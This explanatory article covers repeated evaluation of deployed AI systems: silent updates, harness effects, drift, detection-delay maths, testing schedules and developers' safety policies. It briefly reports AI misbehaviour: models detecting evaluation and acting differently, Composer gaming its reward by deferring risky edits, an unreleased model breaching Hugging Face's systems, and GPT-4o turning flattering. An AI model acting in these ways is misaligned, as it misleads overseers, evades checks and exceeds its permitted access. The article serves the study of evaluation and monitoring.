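# Repeated evaluation of AI systems after release: how to detect changes in capability

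## What can change after release, and what repeated tests measure

Repeated evaluation of an AI system means testing it again at intervals after its release and comparing the results. Testers do this to learn whether the system can now do more than it could at release, has become worse at something, or treats people differently. Many AI products run on a large language model, a program that uses billions of numerical parameters, called weights, to produce text, including commands to other software. The company that trains the model, the provider, usually keeps the weights on its own computers. Other firms build products on the model without holding a copy of it. Their software sends a request containing the model's name through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer.

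People rarely use a bare model, so testers examine the system under test, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, settings and interface at the time of a test round. A round is one complete run of the planned tests at one stage after release, and the baseline is the earlier round with which testers compare it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into three layers. The model layer holds the weights. The system layer holds the standing instructions, filters, tools, rules that route a request to one model or another, and the amount of computation per answer. The surface layer includes differences between a chatbot and the API behind it, and switches of model in the middle of a conversation. According to the paper, governance rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes happen in the system layer.

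### One agent over a year

In an invented example, an online furniture shop puts a customer-service agent on its website in January. The agent answers questions about orders and warranties and drafts refund requests, which an employee approves. Before the launch, the staff wrote 200 customer questions, decided the correct answer to each, and tested the agent on all of them. It answered 168 correctly, or 84%.

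In March the provider puts new weights behind the old name, so the shop's software sends the same request as before but receives answers from a different model. This can happen because many model names are aliases, which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name denotes one fixed version. The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through several versions since it became available in May 2024. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias stands for. Providers' announcements do not always specify whether the weights changed. For example, an entry of February 10, 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announces an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API and describes a more measured tone, but leaves this open.

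In April the shop's own staff add an instruction to keep every answer under 80 words. Customers like the shorter answers, but the agent now leaves out conditions that matter in warranty cases. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real change of this kind. On April 16, 2026, after weeks of internal tests that showed no harm, the company added a length limit to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

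In June the shop connects the agent to its payment system, so that the agent can issue refunds of up to €100 without an employee. The weights are the same as in May, but a wrong answer can now lead to a wrong refund. Providers also add tools to finished products. The November 13, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, covers ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an assistant make purchases that the user has approved.

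In August the shop pays for a larger reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning the model may produce before it answers. Scores on complicated warranty cases rise. The provider can also reduce the budget without any action by the customer. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, "Extended", which it restored on February 4.

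In September some of the shop's users change what the agent can do. A few professional resellers, who handle hundreds of returns, write a program that splits a difficult claim into small questions, keeps notes from one chat to the next, and tries again after a refusal. Testers call this kind of software a harness when they use it to give a model tools, memory and retries, and users can build one too. The resellers get results that no single chat with the same agent produces. The testing organisation Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, describes the same pattern and concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the method of testing is a claim about only one test configuration.

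In November, the provider starts training the model on the shop's conversations while the agent is in use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then deploys it. It also distinguishes learning from memory. If the agent looks up an old order or a customer's name, the weights don't change, and the shop can correct a mistake by deleting the record. Training stores what the model learns in the weights, and nobody yet knows how to remove it reliably. The same weights also determine whether the model refuses harmful requests. In one of the essay's invented scenarios, users who object to a refusal mostly have good reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even without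 an attacker.

As of January 2026, the essay's view was that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable models. A similar method already runs in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Each version doesn't change while in use, so this is a fast series of updates rather than learning in mid-conversation. The distinction hardly matters for someone who tests once a quarter, because at full speed Cursor would release more than 400 versions between two rounds of testing. The company is an exception so far, and it calls the similar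 approach behind its text-prediction feature "unusual".

### Capability, propensity and drift

Capability is what a competent person can get a system to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar view from philosophy, that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). A test score records performance. In the example, the resellers got more out of the agent in September, although the shop's system was the same as at the end of August. A test made up of single chats at that point would have understated what the system could do. A later round of testing therefore has to answer two easily confused questions: whether the system differs from its baseline under the old method, and how much it can do under the best current method.

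Propensity is what a system tends to do without being pushed towards it. It is awkward to score because more of it is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing tests for mixing propensity with capability when situations vary in difficulty. It proposes a hill-shaped curve, in which the chance of success on a task is high when the system's propensity lies inside a certain band and falls off on both sides. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), annotators give each task a lower and an upper bound, [b_l, b_u]. Researchers use instructions to push a model to levels between −3 and +3, score its responses against the bounds, and estimate the model's own position, θ, by statistical fitting. For example, suppose the propensity is caution about refunds, and the right band for a certain claim runs from −1 to +1. An agent at −2 would pay anyone who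 asks, while one at +2 would turn away a customer with a valid receipt. An update that moved θ from 0 to +2 would lower the score on that claim even if the agent understood warranties as well as before.

Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour between rounds of testing, whether or not its capability changed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model's answers had become overly agreeable. This was drift in a propensity, meaning how the model tends to behave, and it happened while the product name stayed the same. A test of mathematics or programming could easily have missed it.

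A total score can hide changes in which errors a system makes. Suppose the shop repeats its 200 questions in December and the agent again gets 168 right, but 15 of the answers that were right in January are now wrong and 15 that were wrong are now right. The score is still 84%, yet 15 kinds of customer are worse off. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares whole tables of errors. Each entry C(i, j) is the share of items whose true label is i and to which the service gives the label j, and the change between two dates is ΔC = C(new) − C(old). In the paper's illustration, a service that sorts texts into positive and negative gains 2 percentage points of accuracy because it mistakes fewer negative texts for positive (down 3 points), although it mistakes more positive texts for negative (up 1 point). Whether this is an improvement depends on which error does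 more harm, which the table doesn't measure. At the furniture shop, a refund paid wrongly hurts the shop, while a refund wrongly refused hurts the customer.

### Why one test before release is not enough

An evaluation can go out of date even if the model's weights stay frozen. The payment tool and the resellers' harness would have put January's result out of date without any change to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a reasonable case for testing once, arguing that an evaluation remains valid until the next version if the weights are frozen. That argument covers only the weights, and it is strongest for a firm that downloads them and runs the model itself, since no outside party can then swap them.

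When a provider controls the model, the deployer may not learn that an earlier evaluation no longer applies. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models decide in September 2025 whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route used for the audit. The one still available under its old name continued to favour founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths as large as before. One model on one task is weak evidence of how quickly results go out of date in general, but it does show that an unchanged name does not guarantee unchanged results. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none whose public information lets an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

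Even a system that nobody changes can behave in ways its testers did not expect. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that real users behave in more ways than testers can rehearse. They add that researchers have found some models detecting that they were being evaluated. This is called evaluation awareness, and such models may act differently in use. Some behavior also cannot be tested at release because the situation has not yet arisen. In January, nobody at the shop could have tested how the agent spends money, because it did not have any.

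### Rounds, monitoring and audits

Test rounds, continuous monitoring and audits are different activities with overlapping names. In a round of tests, the testers choose the questions and know most of the right answers beforehand. Continuous monitoring means watching real use, where usually nobody knows the right answer. An audit is a judgement against a standard. Facchini defines an algorithmic audit as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard by someone other than the system's maker. Usage varies a good deal. Rao and colleagues, for example, divide monitoring into six categories and use the word for any measurement after deployment, including tests. The narrower sense of monitoring is more useful to a tester because test rounds and monitoring of real use have nearly opposite weaknesses.

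Suppose refunds at the furniture shop rise by a third in July. Monitoring detects the increase within days but doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have become lax, or a shipment of tables may have arrived with cracked legs. The 200 fixed questions can distinguish between these explanations because cracked tables don't affect the score, but they cannot reveal a problem that no one thought to write a question about. Neither the refund count nor the score measures whether the agent's conduct is acceptable. If it approves claims in fluent English more readily than the same claims in broken English, someone has to judge that difference against a rule on equal treatment.

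In practice, each activity informs the others. Monitoring alone can be enough to act on. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected more flagged content. Jackson and colleagues noticed in live data that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. It had learned in training to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it did not write, so they corrected the reward. The Anthropic case was harder. Complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026, but at first they looked like normal variation in user feedback and did not match anything in the company's existing tests. The complaints showed the company where to look, but only broader tests exposed the effect of the length limit.

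The shop can also use test results to decide what to count in live conversations. If a round finds that the agent accepts claims without receipts, for example, the shop can count how often that happens with customers. An auditor's standard determines which questions belong in the next round. The auditor also needs the results of recent rounds, because a verdict holds only while the system resembles the one that was tested. Facchini calls that period the temporal validity of the result.

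### Where the practice comes from

Re-testing of commercial AI began before chatbots, with services that labelled images, speech and text. In spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, Chen and colleagues sent the same twelve datasets to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 pairings of a service with a dataset. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because the newer version more often transcribed "four" as "five". Since the data were identical, the services must have changed. In *HAPI* (short for "History of APIs"), Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 1,761,417 outputs from 2020 to 2022 and found shifts in more than 60% of 63 pairings, some up and some down. On another set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4 points in a year while about a fifth of its answers changed.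 The record is coarse because three kinds of service were tested every year and the other three only twice, but the method of sending the same questions to a service over time is still used.

In 2023 researchers began applying repeated testing to chatbots, starting with a comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) surveys the studies that followed. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The survey reports that none of these studies states the smallest difference it could detect. Meanwhile, government institutes and developers of the most capable models built up tests for dangerous capabilities. In a typical test described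 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, experts give a fixed model increasingly sophisticated requests for help with biological weapons and report how much it reveals. These tests added a deliberate effort to draw out the most a system can do. According to *Frontier Lag*, the UK's AI Security Institute now treats any single result as a snapshot and looks for the trend across models and testing methods.

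### The order of the work

Testers begin a repeated evaluation by setting the dates of the rounds and naming the events or readings that will trigger an early one. They then decide what may improve between rounds and what must stay the same, beginning with a core set of questions. Before interpreting a difference in scores, they test an unchanged system repeatedly to see how much its scores vary. If the system can act through tools, they test what it can do without help and whether it does things that nobody asked for or allowed. Between rounds they monitor live use, and they check separately whether the system's errors affect some groups of people more than others. When a score changes, they trace the change to the weights, the instructions, a tool, a setting or the test itself, and decide whether to accept it, restrict the system or return to an earlier version. This work requires money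 and access to the system, which the testers have to secure before the first round.

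## Deciding when to test again

Testers can start a new round of tests on a set date, after an event that affects the system, or when a measurement changes. Most published schedules combine these rules because each misses changes that another would catch.

### Dates, events and measurements

Testing at a fixed interval requires no information from the provider. If the furniture shop had tested every 90 days from its launch in January, it would have run a round in April even without knowing that the weights had changed in March. But fixed intervals can miss temporary changes. OpenAI's accidental cut to the "Extended" thinking time lasted 25 days, so a customer who tested every 90 days, on dates unrelated to the fault, had a 28% chance of running a round during it.

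A tight deadline can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, originally set an interval of three months between evaluations. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of evaluations finished three days late. The extra days let its staff improve elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do, and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing. A company has its own reasons to prefer fewer tests, but hurried tests do find less of what a model can do.

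The second rule relies on triggers, which are events or readings, chosen in advance, that start a round before its scheduled date. Useful events include new weights, a new tool, a wider permission, a new group of users and an incident. When the shop makes the change itself, it can test before any customer uses the result. Triggers only work if somebody notices the event, and the shop gets no signal from a silent swap of weights or from the resellers' harness.

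An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a new software release. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented scenario in which an agent keeps a picture of a military situation across changes of watch. The agent passes on its own earlier inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which, and this stored material shapes what it does next. Because the version number stays the same, nothing prompts a new test. The scenario illustrates a gap that the researchers found when they reviewed 240 documented testing practices, in which repeat testing depends on declared software releases.

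A growth trigger starts a round of testing when a measure of capability has risen by a set amount. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' rules by the research organisation METR, includes two examples. The Korean company Naver aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, and uses the amount of computing as one indicator of that growth. Magic, which builds programming models, must set up full tests for dangerous capabilities once its models score 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Such rules direct effort to the models that have improved most on the chosen measure, but they miss changes it doesn't capture. A trigger based on computing power would not have caught GPT-4o's shift towards flattery or the shop's new payment tool. Customers also usually cannot see how much computing went into a model.

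### How long a lasting change goes unnoticed

Suppose that a lasting change happens at a random moment, that rounds take place every T days, and that each round after the change detects it with probability p, independently of the others. On average the next round comes T/2 days after the change. If every round succeeded, the delay would end there. The number of rounds up to and including the first success averages 1/p, however, so the testers wait through a further 1/p − 1 intervals on average. The mean delay is

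T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If rounds are 90 days apart and each has an independent probability p = 0.8 of detecting a change, detection takes 90 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 67.5 days on average. Any 90-day stretch contains one round, so one change in five remains undetected after 90 days and one in 25 after 180.

The delay in this formula ends on the day of the successful round, before anyone has analysed the answers. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union's guide for providers of the most capable models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including preparation and analysis. If all this work starts on the scheduled date, the mean delay in the example rises to about 95 days.

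Testing more often can make up for a lower chance of detecting a change in each round. A round every 45 days with detection probability p = 0.5 has the same mean delay, 67.5 days, as the quarterly round with p = 0.8. A small monthly test needs a p of only about 0.36 to match that delay, although more rounds also bring more false alarms.

The assumption of independence is the one most likely to fail. If none of the shop's 200 questions concerns orders that arrive in two deliveries, every round will miss a change in how the agent handles them, and a shorter interval won't help. Even when every change is detectable, using an average value of p underestimates the delay. Suppose each round always finds half of the changes and finds each of the others with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the mean delay is 45 days for the easy changes and 105 for the hard ones, or 75 overall. Adding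 questions about poorly covered situations may therefore shorten the delay more than adding rounds.

### How fast an interval ages

An interval between tests that once seemed short can become too long as AI models improve. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, so time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days, based on data since 2024, which implies a factor of about 4. This faster estimate is less certain because METR corrected its method in March and lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

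Both trends run across successive models, so the shop's agent gains from them only when somebody replaces its model or harness. Between replacements, its time horizon does not double every four months. If the provider moves the alias from an old model to one released a year later, the agent may gain a year's progress overnight. For the shop, a replacement is therefore a better reason to test than the general pace of AI. A provider that releases a new model every few months has more reason to shorten its regular testing interval.

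### What developers and governments require

The July 2025 code by Samwald and colleagues uses dates, events and measurements to determine when the companies that sign it test their models again. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Each company must choose and justify trigger points for light tests. It may define them by elapsed time, training compute, user access, the computation used per answer, or affordances (what a model's tools and surroundings allow it to do). Under Measure 3.2, the full evaluations must cover propensities and effects as well as capabilities, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Measure 3.5 also requires companies to monitor models after release and give enough outside evaluators free access.

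The results feed into a Model Report, in which the company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include further training, access to more tools, new uses, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. Better methods can require a new assessment even of an unchanged model. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

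For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, if the model is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company can hardly know that nothing has changed without testing, so the last exemption depends on how reliable its light tests are. An update doesn't always require a complete set of new tests, because the company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

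American state laws put more weight on reports and audits. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They also send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois adds annual audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a developer keeps to its testing schedule, but an annual audit cannot replace that schedule, because testing once a year would take about 274 days on average to detect a change if each test had a probability p = 0.8 of detecting it.

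Anthropic's former policy shows how hard it is to base a testing schedule on growth in capability. Until February 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both would have met it. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and elicitation. This second criterion was in effect a fixed interval, because the company had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements than by the calendar.

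The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 uses a reporting schedule instead of these criteria. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as certain internal models. A significantly more capable public model requires a separate analysis when it is released. An internal model requires one within 30 days of a finding that it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model already analysed in public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports assess overall risk as well as presenting test results. Each report must include evaluation results, but the timing rules set no maximum age for them, so a new report can rely partly on old tests.

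OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on events to trigger testing. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which the company has not yet documented safeguards. An existing model can come back under the rules if it gains important new features, or if a small update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, though someone must first measure that gain. OpenAI also treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower limit on what users may later get from a model. This is a good reason to test unchanged models again, but the framework's rule on coverage doesn't say when. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model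 approached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind ties re-testing to gains in capability. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called for a new risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This duty ended when the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one. The second condition leaves a gap, because customers may still be using the older model. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which start a proportionate assessment before a model reaches the company's critical levels, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In METR's comparison of December 2025, Microsoft also had a fixed interval, with a screening test at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and new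 tools.

These rules apply to the companies that develop models, so they don't require the furniture shop to test its agent. A provider's assessment won't cover the shop's own instructions or its €100 refund limit.

### Why the best interval remains an open question

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor AI systems as an open question, and they count repeated testing as a form of monitoring. Their report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It describes obstacles that help explain why the question is still open. Validated methods are scarce, companies share little information about model components and incidents, and organisations struggle to find qualified staff while their systems grow quickly.

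A simple calculation shows why these gaps matter. Let c be the cost of a round, λ the number of harmful changes per day, and h the harm that each one does per day until a round finds it. If such changes are rare enough not to overlap, the average cost per day is c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2), which is lowest when

T = √( c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)) ).

If changes become four times as frequent, the best interval is half as long. Most testers know c but can only guess the other values. Providers do not announce every change, so λ is uncertain, and few testers have measured p. The harm h depends on what the system does; a wrong refund does less harm than a wrong medical instruction. No single interval suits every system, and the formula gives only a rough starting point for any one of them.

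### A schedule for the furniture shop

The following schedule is for the shop's second year. A fixed-setup run uses the same items, harness, effort and scoring as the baseline, and a best-effort run uses the best tools and methods available at the time. Refund tests run on a copy of the payment system that moves no money.

| When | What the shop runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 50 of the 200 questions, with a copy of the agent's current stored notes | The provider may change the model without notice, and the notes may alter the agent's behaviour with no change of version. |
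| Every 90 days | A fixed-setup run with all 200 questions and the refund tests | The small test will miss some changes, and wrong refunds cost money every day. |
| Every six months | A best-effort run | Users' methods improve even if the shop changes nothing. A longer interval leaves time for careful elicitation. |
| Before the shop changes an instruction, tool, reasoning budget or refund limit | The full fixed-setup run, plus new questions about the change | The shop controls the date, so customers need not be the first to find a fault. |
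| Within two working days of a new model version | The monthly test, then the full run within two weeks | A replacement can bring a large gain or loss at once. |
| Before the shop opens to a new group, such as customers in another country | Questions in that group's language and about its consumer law | The old questions contain no evidence about these customers. |
| After a serious wrong refund, or if weekly refunds rise by a third | The refund tests, then the full run if they fail | The live figures cannot distinguish a lax agent from a bad batch of tables. |
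| After an unusually large rise or fall in the monthly score | The full run; after a rise, an early best-effort run as well | A fall may mean a fault, and a rise may mean that users can get more out of the agent. |
| 120 days after the last full run, if no new one is complete | No test; an employee approves every refund again | The limit allows for the 90-day interval and about four weeks of work. |

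The last entry adapts a proposal by Richard and colleagues, who recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. If postponing a round had no consequence, a busy shop could do so indefinitely while its agent kept paying refunds based on an old result.

The monthly test is worth having even if it is weak. Suppose it detects a lasting change with probability 0.4, and the full run that replaces it every third month detects one with probability 0.8. If the rounds are independent, the mean delay falls from 67.5 days with the quarterly run alone to about 39 days. Both probabilities are guesses. The monthly questions also come from the same 200 as the full run, so the rounds aren't fully independent and the real gain will be smaller. The shop can check the guesses by making a known change to a test copy of the agent, such as April's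 80-word limit, and counting how often each test detects it. Before the year begins, it should also write down the exact readings that will start a round, so that nobody can dismiss an unwelcome reading after seeing it.

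## Keeping test rounds comparable

A schedule gives the furniture shop a series of scores, but two scores can differ because the test changed rather than the agent. Someone may have reworded a question, an automatic update may have altered the harness, or the grading program may have become stricter. Testers can distinguish these effects from changes in the agent only if they record the full set-up each round, keep part of the test fixed, and measure the effect of anything they change in the rest.

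### The test record

| Entry | What to write down | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and date | The name sent, the name returned, and when the run began and ended | Could the provider have replaced the model between rounds? |
| Interface | API or website, and which company hosted the model | Did the answers come by the route that customers use? |
| Instructions | The full text, including its formatting | Did the shop's own wording cause the difference? |
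| Tools | Their definitions, permissions, software versions and network access | Could the agent do or look up something new? |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) and the number of attempts per item | Did luck or extra attempts raise the score? |
| Reasoning budget | The effort setting and the limits on tokens and time | Did the agent have more room to work? |
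| Harness version | The release number, and the rules for retries and memory | Did the testing software change? |
| Scorer version | The code, the answer key and any model that acts as judge | Would the old answers get the same marks today? |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, tool call, refusal and failed connection | Can someone mark the round again without repeating it? |

*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example of how much detail to give about a test's setup. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The page gives the whole prompt, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens), a 30-second limit on each run of code, and the exact versions of eight software libraries.

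The harness version is easy to neglect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular programming harnesses, and even the paper's own carefully controlled runs of Claude Code span releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. None of the three harnesses tested in the paper sends sampling settings, so the provider's defaults apply. Testers should record that the defaults were used, because a provider can change them.

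Small mismatches in the test environment can also lower scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. Failed connections can lower scores too. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, 8 of the 48 had connection errors, and most of those counted as wrong answers. If a tester doesn't record such failures separately, fixing the connection will look like progress by the model in the next round.

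### Fixed-setup and best-effort runs

Of the two kinds of full run in the shop's schedule, the fixed-setup run shows whether the system has changed, and the best-effort run shows what it can do now. Suppose the shop's agent scored 84% in January. A year later it scores 81% under the same method, and 91% in a new harness that splits difficult claims into parts, as the resellers' program did. The rise of 7 points then has two components:

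91 − 84 = (81 − 84) + (91 − 81) = −3 + 10.

If the shop did only the best-effort run, it would report a better agent and miss that ordinary customers are getting worse answers. It still needs that run to find out how much a determined user can now get out of the agent.

A well-known pair of scores from September 2026 shows how far apart the two kinds of run can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation behind it published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a technique called compaction. The two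 headline scores also come from different effort settings, so the fair comparison is along a row of this table:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the choice of harness changes Astra's score by about 36 points. The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the other, where Astra is close to the maximum score. The Standard harness understates what Astra can do, but it gives every provider's model the same interface and leaves room for a better model to score higher. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

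Comparing scores from different harnesses produces a false trend. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

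Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, and argues that such gaps are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers present as progress between models. Liu and Han object that almost all such comparisons use single runs. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently better, but a few combinations of model and harness stood out. With one model, whose answers it cut off at a length limit, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. With another model, it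 scored 14 points above one of them.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference. Claude Code beat METR's own simple harness in 50.7% of resampled results for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

These findings are compatible if well-made harnesses perform about equally except when one doesn't provide something a particular model needs, such as its earlier reasoning or enough space to finish an answer. Testers can't know beforehand which model this will affect. A harness that suited the baseline may therefore hold back its successor, which is another reason to add a best-effort run. The problem also varies by test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings match across harnesses and found values from 0.151 on a web browsing test to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the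 lower figure is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). The paper recommends using several harnesses if the question is about the model. If the question is about a deployed product, as it is for the shop, the product's own harness is part of the system under test.

### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains on one scale. Its unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as using five times the training compute. The table gives one-time costs as shares of the original training compute and running costs as multiples of the normal cost per answer.

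| Technique | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and others | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting: asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Harness: an agent that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
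| Sampling: writing 100 solutions and submitting the one that a second model rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers instead of running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and they warn against relying on any single figure. The gains also depend on the task. Training a model on human examples and preferences gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, but none on many other language tests. The table is now mostly of historical interest, since current models reason step by step without being asked. Its main point, that people with little money can get much more out of a finished model, still holds. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety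 buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the dangerous one.

Newer measurements range from very large gains to almost none. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while producing a sixth as much text, when the company retained the model's reasoning and switched on compaction. OpenAI tested its own product and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this. By contrast, when METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

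*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the agent's strategy setting on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's average reward moved by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, chance could explain much of that change, and the paper estimates the noise in one combination at 0.133. Gains from fine-tuning can also depend on the set-up. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, so a best-effort run should try a fine-tuned model in the harness it was tuned for.

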